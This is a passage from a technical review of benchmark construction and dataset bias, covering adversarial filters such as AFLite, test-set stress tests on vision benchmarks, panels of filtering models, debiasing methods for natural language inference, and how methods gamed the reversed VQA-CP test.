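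Using BERT as the filter wasn't enough to repair the dataset, since a filter can only choose from the candidates it is given. BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75% when the researchers used it to filter endings from the old language model, because even the most convincing of those endings didn't read like human writing. With endings from GPT, a better language model, accuracy fell below 30%.

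HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, has 70,000 questions with endings generated by GPT, and it adds how-to articles from WikiHow. The filter, BERT-Large, used the context as well as the endings. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. The best older model from the SWAG tests scored 59% on SWAG and 33% on HellaSwag.

HellaSwag didn't stay resistant to partial-input models either. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger later found that Llama 2 picked the right ending 58.5% of the time without the context, more often than BERT-Large had with the context. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, since the correct endings were taken directly from WikiHow articles that are on the web.

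### AFLite

AFLite, the filter that Herlihy and Rudinger applied to MedNLI, removes items instead of rewriting their wrong answers. Sakaguchi and colleagues developed it for WinoGrande, a large set of commonsense problems in which a model must decide which of two things fills a blank in a sentence. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then studied it on other datasets. It works as follows:

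1. Fine-tune a model on a small sample of the data, and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn each of the other items into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other part.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, but keep any item whose score is below a threshold.
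5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

In symbols, if $E(i)$ is the list of predictions for item *i* from classifiers that did not train on it, the predictability score is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of predictions in } E(i) \text{ equal to } y_i}{\text{number of predictions in } E(i)}$$

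An item that 11 of 12 such classifiers get right scores 0.92. One lucky guess is therefore not enough to remove an item, whereas it can be when a single baseline determines the split.

Repeated filtering also helps avoid the reversed cues that a single pass leaves behind, as in the earlier example of "is sleeping". If AFLite removes the contradiction examples containing that phrase a few at a time, it trains new classifiers on the remaining data in each round, and the phrase stops predicting contradiction once enough of those examples are gone. This only works if the batches are small enough that AFLite doesn't remove too many of them before retraining.

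For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa-large as the model in step 1, with both sentences as input. AFLite cut the dataset from 550,000 items to 182,000. A RoBERTa model trained and tested on the filtered data scored 62%, compared with 92% on the original.

A lower score could partly be the result of less training data, so they also trained RoBERTa on a random 182,000 items. They compared all three versions on HANS, a test in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. These are the accuracies for its three types of item:

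| Training data | Same words, any order | Unbroken string from the premise | Complete phrase from the premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| AFLite's third | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the filtered third score 25 to 38 points higher than models trained on the random third, and they also outscore models trained on the full dataset. So AFLite does more than shrink the data, and it seems to weaken a word-overlap cue that a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect. Scores on complete phrases varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the filtered data. On seven other kinds of test item, training on the filtered and full sets gave scores within three points of each other.

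RoBERTa could use patterns that span both sentences, such as Feng and colleagues' link between "crying" and "camera", so the filter can remove items that contain them. But it can also remove items that RoBERTa gets right by inference. If a model correctly predicts that a smiling boy isn't crying, the filter can't distinguish inference from a learned word association. Le Bras and colleagues treat whatever the linear classifiers can predict as bias. That assumption is reasonable when the features are weak, but it becomes less safe as the model that supplies them gets better at the task.

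### Are filtered sets fair to every model?

Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 items right, and 70 of those are the same items. If we keep only the 20 items that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores zero, while the second gets 10 of them right and scores 50%. Filtering with the second model instead reverses the result. Neither ranking is informative, because the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

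AFLite is gentler than this, but Phang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used it to filter four benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. A model did disproportionately badly when the filter had started from the same pretrained model, even though the two were fine-tuned separately and so never had the same final weights.

Leaving out those cases didn't make the rankings stable. With strong filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on SNLI and MultiNLI, close enough that a few items could change their order. On two commonsense benchmarks, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models stayed further above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, though the exact order depended on the filter.

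Phang and colleagues also saw the weakest models improve slightly as the filter got stronger. One of their explanations is that weak filters keep items that contradict simple cues, and weak models get those items wrong. This may be the overshooting problem again. Their version of AFLite had no limit on how many test items it could remove per round, and it usually removed more than half in the first round.

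One of the four authors, Samuel Bowman, had made a broader objection earlier in 2021 in a paper with George Dahl. They argued that building a test set around the failures of current models guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities the test is supposed to measure.

BERT-Large scored highest of all the models tested on HellaSwag, even though it was the filter. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a dataset built to be hard for BERT had become hard for every other model too. But the other models were weaker to begin with, so BERT-Large could have lost many points and still come first, and it probably did. On WikiHow questions that humans had not checked, BERT-Large scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was the filter and 41% when BERT-Large itself was. Part of that 22-point drop comes from the stronger filter, which would have lowered other models' scores too, and the rest is a penalty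 specific to BERT-Large.

Phang and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out adversarial filtering, and they suggest that noise could explain part of the instability. If most of the remaining items are too hard for any of the models, scores will be close to chance and the ranking will be mostly noise. A larger test set would reduce this noise but not the penalty for models that resemble the filter.

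The objection is weaker for partial-input filters. If a full-input model does badly on the SNLI hard subset because it relies on the same hypothesis cues as fastText, the test is working as intended. Some unfairness remains because models from the same family as the filter model may also make the same guesses on items that contain no cue, and the filter keeps the items where those guesses are wrong.

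### Training on the test set

The filters for SWAG, HellaSwag and SNLI learned from the data they filtered. Most filters for vision benchmarks don't learn from the benchmark's data, often because it has no training set. The Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues needs no separate training set because it trains Qwen2-7B on the text of four fifths of the test set at a time.

Each question gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

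A high score flags a question as answerable without the image or video, and the average measures how exposed the whole benchmark is. Comparing that average with the same model's score before training shows how much it learned from the test set:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | GPT-4o, without images or video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 34.0 |
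| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | 52.3 |

(The GPT-4o column is ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.)

MMStar looks similar to VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions before training, but training produces a much smaller gain on MMStar, which earlier filtering and human selection had already cleaned up.

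VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which tests counting, position and depth in pictures, both use question templates, and many of the patterns in their answers are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases are the closer object in none of 42. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size from the average without using the video.

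On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o gets more than half of the multiple-choice questions right without the images, but Qwen2-7B learns almost nothing from training on the test set, although its ordinary accuracy rises by 5.4 points, about as much as on MMStar. The correct blind answers on MMMU therefore seem to come mostly from general knowledge. Measuring only the gain from training would miss this weakness, just as running only the blind test would miss the one in VSI-Bench.

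Random folds may exaggerate what a model can learn, because questions about the same room can end up in both the training and test parts. Keeping each room's questions together reduced Qwen2-7B's gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain comes from patterns that hold across rooms. Models can also learn these patterns without access to the test set. The large rise in LLaVA-Video-7B's score without video came from fine-tuning on 10,000 questions that the researchers had generated from other rooms using the same templates.

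### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then used the scores to build a filter called Iterative Bias Pruning. Like AFLite, it removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and rescores the rest after each batch. It stops when it has removed a chosen number of questions or when no remaining score is above a threshold.

They made the set they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, not with this algorithm but with hand-written rules for each type of question, such as removing objects whose size is close to the average for their category. Applying the rules lowered the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 points to 16.7.

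Random removal of the same number of questions left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the change depends on which questions are removed. The same comparison for the automatic method gives a weaker result:

| Method | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
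| Automatic, within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

The gap grew by more than three points for only two of the seven models tested, a fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and Cambrian-S, which was built for spatial reasoning in video. These two also had the highest original scores without video. For the other five, the change ranged from -0.5 to +2.2 points. Perhaps these five had never learned most of VSI-Bench's cues, so removing the cues made little difference.

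On MMMU, where there was little to learn, pruning did no better than removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 multiple-choice questions on which training had helped Qwen2-7B most. The gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 points to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. This null result is expected if the method works, but it isn't strong evidence, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

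Pruning also changed what VSI-Bench tests. The rules removed 86% of the medium questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy questions, which had been fewer than the medium ones, now outnumber them four to one. Brown and colleagues therefore present the pruned set as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. They didn't run the stress test again on the pruned set to check for new cues.

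Which questions get removed still depends on the choice of model. On VSI-Bench, a second version of the stress test uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with hand-made features such as the average size of each kind of object. When the forest removed 1,000 questions and Qwen2-7B removed 200, they had 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two methods ranked questions differently, which explains some of the disagreement, but even two similar language models don't fully agree. When Llama 3 8B replaced Qwen2-7B, about 60% of the top 1,000 questions stayed the same, compared with about 21% expected by chance.

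If these figures are representative, two good baselines for SNLI would agree far more often than chance but still disagree on a large share of the items.

### Panels of models

Using several models is a natural response to this disagreement. ReClor's five options-only models together found far more easy questions than any one did alone. Recent vision benchmarks use even more models, but usually don't train them on the benchmark.

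The largest is in DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of 33 datasets. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI team, 2026) ran 27 vision-language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on every question without its image. The number of correct models needed to remove a question depends on how easy the question is to guess. For open-ended answers, one is enough according to the text, though a figure caption implies that it takes two. The threshold is higher for multiple choice and other questions with few plausible answers.

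When many models are used to filter a dataset, the filter has to require more than one correct answer before removing a question. If 27 models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right 99.96% of the time, so removing every question that any model answered correctly would remove almost everything. The DatologyAI team also turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones where possible, which makes lucky guesses much rarer.

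Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, used a consensus rule instead. To shrink 43 benchmarks while preserving the ranking of models, they first removed questions on which the models' average score without the image was at least two thirds. The panel apparently had 12 models. If they all guessed independently, at least eight would be right on only 0.3% of four-option questions, but on 19% of yes/no questions.

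The two rules give very different results on VQA v2, which is in both collections. The DatologyAI team report that models could answer over 70% of its questions without the image. Ok and colleagues removed 28% of its questions (59,226 of 214,354) for this reason.

VQA v2's design suggests that 70% is too high. A blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question can be right about only one picture in each of VQA v2's pairs. If every question had such a pair, removing 70% of the questions would remove both questions in at least 40% of the pairs. Both can be removed only if different models gave different answers to the same text, so these removals reflect disagreement within the panel rather than wording that gives away the answer.

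A consensus rule can also go wrong. POPE is a benchmark of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, with equal numbers of both answers. Ok and colleagues classified exactly 4,500 of them as answerable without the image. This would happen if most of the models always gave the same answer, probably "no", when they had no picture. The remaining questions would then all have the other answer, and a model could get them all right by repeating it. This is a guess, because Ok and colleagues don't report the mix of answers after filtering, but it would be easy to check.

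Filtering also reduces coverage unevenly. The same rule removed 76% of ScienceQA, 53% of the diagram questions in AI2D and 9% of MMMU-Pro. Unless someone reweights the benchmarks afterwards, subjects that models do well on count for less.

Filtering tends to collect bad labels, so DatBench adds a check for them. When all 27 models got a question wrong with the image, the DatologyAI team had GPT-5.2 check whether the gold label was wrong, the question ambiguous or the image too blurry. This removed 24% of MMMU-Pro. The team accepts that the judge will sometimes discard a valid question. The valid questions it discards are probably among the hardest, since easy ones never reach the judge.

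### Unnamed filters and shared blind spots

All of these checks depend on knowing which models did the filtering, which papers don't always report. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Su, Lin and colleagues removed questions that could be answered from the text alone, and then questions that were too easy for models that also saw the picture. They don't name the models used in the second step or give the threshold or the number of questions removed, and they acknowledge that the effect on rankings is therefore unknown.

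The choice of screening models affects how the results should be read. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts, and Qwen-3.8-Max solved 63.9%. If only one of them was used in the screening, that could easily account for the 1.7-point difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 37.2%, nine points less than GLM-5.3-Flash, whose name suggests a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at these tasks, or the researchers may have removed the questions it was good at.

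Even a fully documented panel may consist of models so similar that they miss the same questions. Of DatBench's 27 models, 21 belong to the Qwen and InternVL families, as do 10 of the 12 that Ok and colleagues appear to have used. Neither panel includes a proprietary model, so filtering with either may keep questions that a larger model could answer from knowledge that small open models lack.

Adding models from other companies would help with that, and training the panel on the benchmark's text would expose patterns like the dishwashers. Neither step would reveal a shortcut that needs both the question and the image, because every model in a blind panel is missing the same part of the input.

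## Does a better score on a hard subset carry over to other tests of shortcut use?

Stronger models tend to score higher both on hard subsets and on tests of other shortcuts. But when researchers keep the same model and train it not to rely on one kind of cue, a gain on one test often comes with no change, or a loss, on another. This suggests that hard subsets don't measure resistance to shortcuts in general.

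### HANS and the stress tests

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It tests whether a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Some hypotheses repeat an unbroken string of words from the premise, as when "The senator near the lawyer danced" is paired with "The lawyer danced". Others repeat a complete clause, as when "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" is paired with "The actor slept".

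Each of these three types has 10,000 items generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. Contradiction and neutral count as one answer, "not entailment", and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

This shortcut usually works on MultiNLI, which encourages models to learn it. Among training items whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 where the hypothesis is entailed and 261 where it isn't. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including DAM, ESIM and BERT. All four got nearly all of the entailed HANS items right, but mostly less than 10% of the others. BERT got 0% on items that swap the subject and object.

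The stress tests, from another group, change MultiNLI items in ways that shouldn't affect the label, such as adding "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis. They test for reliance on word overlap, negation and sentence length, and for sensitivity to spelling errors.

### Two ways to train against a known cue

Both debiasing methods below start with a baseline that has learned only the unwanted cue. For item *i*, let $b_i(k)$ be the probability this baseline gives label *k*, and let $y_i$ be the gold label.

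Reweighting multiplies the item's training loss by

$$w_i = 1 - b_i(y_i)$$

so an item that the baseline predicts confidently and correctly hardly counts.

The product of experts multiplies the baseline's probabilities by those of the main model, $p_i(k)$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_i(k) = \frac{p_i(k)\,b_i(k)}{\sum_j p_i(j)\,b_i(j)}$$

Training adjusts only the main model, using the loss of the combined prediction. For testing, researchers remove the baseline.

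Suppose the hypothesis is that a man is sleeping, and the baseline gives 80% to contradiction and 10% to each of the other labels. The main model, which also sees the premise, gives 60% to entailment and 20% to each of the others. The products are 0.06 for entailment, 0.02 for neutral and 0.16 for contradiction, so:

| Gold label | Weight in reweighting | Main model's probability for the gold label | Combined probability |
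| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | 0.2 | 20% | 67% |
| Entailment | 0.9 | 60% | 25% |

If the gold label is contradiction, the baseline already predicts it with high confidence, so the main model gains little from learning the cue. If the gold label is entailment, the main model has to become much more confident in entailment to outweigh the baseline.

### Training against one cue at a time

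Liu and colleagues used both methods on BERT-base, training it on MultiNLI each time. They targeted word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length separately. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, each the median of three runs:

| Model and target | SNLI hard subset | HypoNLI hard set | HANS | Misleading word pairs | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 83.5 |
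| Word overlap, reweighting | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 84.2 |
| Word overlap, product of experts | 71.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis only, reweighting | 72.6 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis only, product of experts | 71.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 83.3 |
| Sentence length, reweighting | 72.6 | 75.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 | 80.3 |
| Sentence length, product of experts | 72.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
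| RoBERTa-large, ordinary training | 80.0 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 89.9 |

The HypoNLI set here is the one selected from MultiNLI using a list of surface patterns. The items with misleading word pairs are those that a simple classifier confidently mislabels when given single words and pairs of words from the two sentences.

Training against word overlap raised the HANS score by up to 7.2 points but slightly lowered both scores that involve hypothesis-only cues. Training against hypothesis-only cues barely changed the SNLI hard score. When the product of experts was used against those cues, it lowered both hypothesis-only scores, although the paper reports that each method helps on the tests for its own target. Reweighting against sentence length did at least as well on those two scores as reweighting against hypothesis-only cues, but its HANS score fell by seven points.

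Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error is more than four points on the HypoNLI set, which has only about 370 items, and about 1.5 points on the SNLI hard subset.

HANS has plenty of items, but scores on it vary a lot between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that models with similar MultiNLI scores can differ widely on HANS. When Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MultiNLI, it averaged about 54% on HANS, almost ten points lower than in the table above. That difference is larger than the gain from training against word overlap.

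The SNLI hard subset was also an unfavorable test for these methods because the hypothesis-only baseline had learned its cues from MultiNLI. When Wu and colleagues used SNLI for both training and testing, the product of experts raised BERT's score on the hard subset from 80.3% to 82.9%.

The choice of training data matters more than any of these methods. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base once on MultiNLI and once on SNLI:

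| Training data | SNLI hard subset | HypoNLI hard set (from MultiNLI) | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 76.6% | 80.9% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 82.2% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Both | 82.8% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

Training the model on SNLI instead of MultiNLI raised its score by 5.6 points on the test of hypothesis-only cues drawn from SNLI, but lowered it by 16.5 points on the one drawn from MultiNLI. So even these two closely related tests don't measure a single kind of resistance to hypothesis-only cues.

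Combining methods also had mixed results. Multiplying the weights for all three targets lowered BERT's HANS score to 54.6%, below the score from any single target. Averaging the predictions of the three reweighted models worked better, scoring 72.5% on HANS and 72.6% on the SNLI hard subset. But Liu and colleagues don't report an average of three ordinary BERT models, which might also have scored higher than a single model.

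### What ten models can show

RoBERTa-large beat every version of BERT-base on all four tests, and other strong models also did well on all of them. Liu and colleagues computed correlations between tests over 30 runs, three for each of ten models trained on MultiNLI. HANS correlated most strongly with the word-pair test and a test that swaps the premise and hypothesis, and less strongly with a test about synonyms and antonyms.

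The correlation between scores on the SNLI hard subset and HANS is 0.94, using the published median for each model. This is weaker evidence for a general resistance to shortcuts than it looks. Three runs of the same model aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 30.

The ten models also form two clusters. Four older models, including DAM and ESIM, scored between 48% and 56% on both tests, while the six pretrained models scored at least 72% on the hard subset and at least 63% on HANS. Any two tests that separate these clusters will correlate highly across all ten models. Within the clusters, the correlation is 0.93 for the pretrained models and −0.96 for the older ones, but the older models' HANS scores are so close to 50% that the differences between them mean little.

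Ordinary MultiNLI accuracy predicts the SNLI hard score better than HANS does, with a correlation of 0.97. Controlling for MultiNLI accuracy lowers the correlation between the SNLI hard score and HANS to about 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with only ten models.

Keeping the model fixed removes most of the differences in general quality. Across the ten versions of BERT-base (the seven above and three that combine targets), the correlation between hard-subset and HANS scores is about −0.2. This doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because the hard-subset scores range only from 70.9% to 72.6%, and much of that variation is probably noise.

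### Removing several cues at once

Wu and colleagues changed the training data instead of the training method. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new inference items, discarded those whose labels received low confidence from a RoBERTa model, and then filtered out items with features too closely tied to one label. These features were words and word pairs, sentence length, word overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT model.

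To measure how closely a feature *x* is tied to a label *l*, they used

$$z(x, l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - \frac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{2}{3} / n}}$$

where *n* is the number of items with the feature and $\hat{p}(l \mid x)$ is the share of them that have the label. The score is zero if the feature says nothing about the label, and random variation rarely takes it much above 2. For the 1,784 SNLI hypotheses with "nobody is", all contradictions, it is about 60.

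The researchers combined the generated items with MultiNLI in three ways and trained BERT-base on each version:

| Training data | SNLI hard subset | HypoNLI hard set | HANS | Misleading word pairs | Stress tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 70.3% | 73.7% | 53.5% | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| MultiNLI plus filtered new items | 73.1% | 76.1% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Both filtered separately | 72.0% | 78.7% | 64.5% | 70.7% | 69.6% |
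| MultiNLI filtered first, then new items filtered to fit | 71.7% | 77.8% | 66.9% | 71.1% | 69.3% |

Every version improved on every test, although the stress test scores barely rose. Training against one cue therefore need not make a model worse on the others. But these results don't show that resistance to one cue carries over to another, because the filter targeted both hypothesis-only cues and word overlap, and the gains on the hard subset and on HANS may come from different parts of it.

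The three versions also rank in opposite orders on the SNLI hard subset and HANS. The version that keeps all of MultiNLI has the best score on the hard subset and the smallest gain on HANS. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so repeating the experiment could change the order.

### Better results elsewhere without a better hard score

A method can also help on other data without raising the hard score. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, weighted each training item by

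$$w_i = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,b_i(y_i) + \epsilon}$$

with *b* from a hypothesis-only BERT model. With ε at zero, an item to which the baseline gives 10% counts eight times as much as one to which it gives 80%, compared with 4.5 times in the reweighting formula above. A larger ε makes the weights more equal.

They trained DIIN with these weights and tested it on easy and hard subsets and on two other datasets, SICK and JOCI. The hypotheses in SICK and JOCI were not written to fit a label, so writing to order can't have left cues in them. These are the results for ε = 0.1:

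| Training set and method | Easy subset | Hard subset | SICK | JOCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI, ordinary | 93.5% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SNLI, reweighted | 87.3% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 84.9% | 66.2% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| MultiNLI, reweighted | 76.3% | 66.1% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

With SNLI, the hard score and both of the other scores rose by one to two points. With MultiNLI, accuracy on JOCI rose by 7.6 points while the hard score stayed the same. Four other values of ε on MultiNLI each improved the JOCI score and lowered the hard score.

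MultiNLI's cues seem to be misleading on JOCI, where a hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI did worse than guessing. Relying on those cues less would help there. On the hard subset, giving most of the training data very little weight may have hurt performance enough to cancel out this benefit. Testing only on the hard subset would not have shown the improvement on JOCI.

### VQA-CP: how researchers gamed a reversed test

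A score on a hard subset can also rise without any real improvement if a method exploits how the test was selected. The clearest example comes from VQA-CP, a rearranged version of VQA v2. Questions that share the same first few words and the same answer all go into either the training set or the test set. An answer that is common for one type of question in training is therefore usually rare in testing.

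Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three problems with how researchers had developed and tested debiasing methods for VQA-CP:

- Most methods relied on the known difference between training and test answers, whether or not their designers intended it.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so nearly all of the researchers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training.
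- To check that a method hadn't damaged ordinary performance, they retrained the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and the damage is much harder to see.

To show how much a model could gain by exploiting the reversed answer frequencies, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless baselines. One picks answers at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in training for that type of question. An inverted version picks them in proportion to the inverse of that frequency. If 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", the inverted version answers "no" 90% of the time. On a test with the proportions exactly reversed, it would be right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time without looking at the picture or reading past the first few words of the question.

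Another baseline trains the UpDown model normally, then discards its favorite answer and gives the next one. The last and most realistic pairs training questions with random pictures and penalizes UpDown for giving the correct answer a high probability. These are the accuracies on the VQA-CP test set, along with those on 8,000 questions held out from the training set:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
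| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% |
| Random, inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| UpDown | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| UpDown, favorite answer discarded | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| UpDown, random-picture penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
| RUBi | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 47.1% | – |
| LMH | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% | – |

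Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The random-picture penalty had the best overall score, 3.4 points above LMH, but it gained almost nothing on the other questions and lost more than ten points on the held-out questions. Retraining on VQA v2 would have shown a loss of only 2.7 points.

When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on questions in the "other" category, a weaker penalty did raise accuracy, from 46.0% to 48.0%, but lowered it by 2.3 points on the held-out questions. They recommend concentrating on this category because it has too many possible answers for guessing to work.

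They also recommend testing the same trained model on ordinary and reversed data, repeating small comparisons with different random seeds, and checking that a method's effect grows with the strength of its penalty. For new benchmarks, they suggest using several splits that reverse different cues to different degrees, and pairs of items in which a small change to the question or picture changes the answer.

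### Could the same thing happen on a hard subset?

A hard subset reverses the shortcut even more completely than VQA-CP does, since the baseline's answer is wrong for every item. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a simple mathematical model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. The classifier adopts the shortcut if the shortcut predicts the label well enough in training, but it does worse than chance on new data only if the shortcut's correlation with the label becomes negative. Selecting the items a baseline gets wrong guarantees such a negative correlation. A low score can therefore reveal reliance on the baseline's cues, but a method that learned to reverse those cues would get a high score.

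The earlier estimates for DAM on SNLI show how much a reversal could be worth. Suppose DAM works out 65.6% of the answers, and on the rest it avoids the label that fastText would choose and guesses between the other two. It would get half of the remaining hard items right and none of the remaining easy ones:

$$\text{hard} = 65.6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 34.4 = 82.8, \qquad \text{easy} = 65.6$$

Its hard score would rise by 13 points, from 69.4% to BERT's level, without any improvement at inference. Its easy score would fall by 27 points.

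Accuracy on the easy subset is therefore a built-in check, which researchers can report directly or work out from the full and hard scores. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on SNLI, combining filtered data with the product of experts raised BERT's hard score from 80.3% to 84.5% but lowered its full score from 90.5% to 87.7%. That implies that accuracy on the easy items fell from about 95.5% to 89%. The drop doesn't prove that the method reversed the hypothesis cues, because a model that had merely stopped using them would also lose accuracy on those items. But since the full score fell, whether the result is a better model depends on how much one values the hard items.

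Reversal is a smaller risk on SNLI than on VQA-CP's yes/no questions. SNLI has three labels, so a model that only avoids the baseline's answer would score just 50%, and recent models score far above that.

Tuning is a problem for both the MultiNLI hard sets and VQA-CP. Wu and colleagues developed their methods using the MultiNLI hard development sets. Unlike the usual practice on VQA-CP, this doesn't use the test labels, but it still favors methods that suit this particular reversal of the link between shortcut and label. Tuning on ordinary data and testing once on the hard subset would be stricter.

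### Separate shortcuts or better models?

Together, these results may mean that each shortcut needs its own test. The experiments with BERT-base support this, since training against word overlap helped on HANS but not on the hard subset. *MiMu* (2025) found something similar in image recognition, where a model relied to different degrees on backgrounds and on watermarks added to the images.

The other explanation is that better models do better on everything. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on the best filtered data raised BERT-base's score on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%, but RoBERTa-base reached 71.2% with ordinary MultiNLI data. RoBERTa-base also scores higher than BERT-base on the SNLI hard subset. We would expect both results if models use cues mainly as a fallback.

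Both readings can be right, because one is about differences between models and the other about changes to a single model. To separate them, a study has to control for general ability.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 language models of up to 32 billion parameters, each on a small sample of SNLI or MultiNLI. They tested each model repeatedly during training on seven other inference datasets, including HANS. They then removed the part of each score that accuracy on the training dataset predicted, and correlated what was left across the seven datasets.

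The correlations between datasets showed no consistent pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models didn't show stronger correlations. Two good models could also have very different final scores. After training on 128 SNLI items, OPT-30B scored 76.8% on SciTail, which is based on science exams, while OLMo2-32B scored 60.7%. On PAWS, which tests sentence pairs with scrambled words, OLMo2-32B scored 69.6% and OPT-30B scored 49.7%, where guessing gives 50%. However, none of the datasets is a hard subset, and 128 items may be too few for a model to learn many of SNLI's cues.

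Results are more mixed for question answering. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models trained on SQuAD by how much they relied on five known shortcuts. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then measured how much each model's accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. This resembles the comparison of easy and hard subsets, but with a separate split for each shortcut.

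They then compared these rankings with the models' rankings on ordinary SQuAD questions and on other datasets. The table gives some of the rank correlations (Kendall's tau):

| Ranking by score on | All five shortcuts, averaged | Distance from the question's words | Words shared with the question | Answer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
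| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
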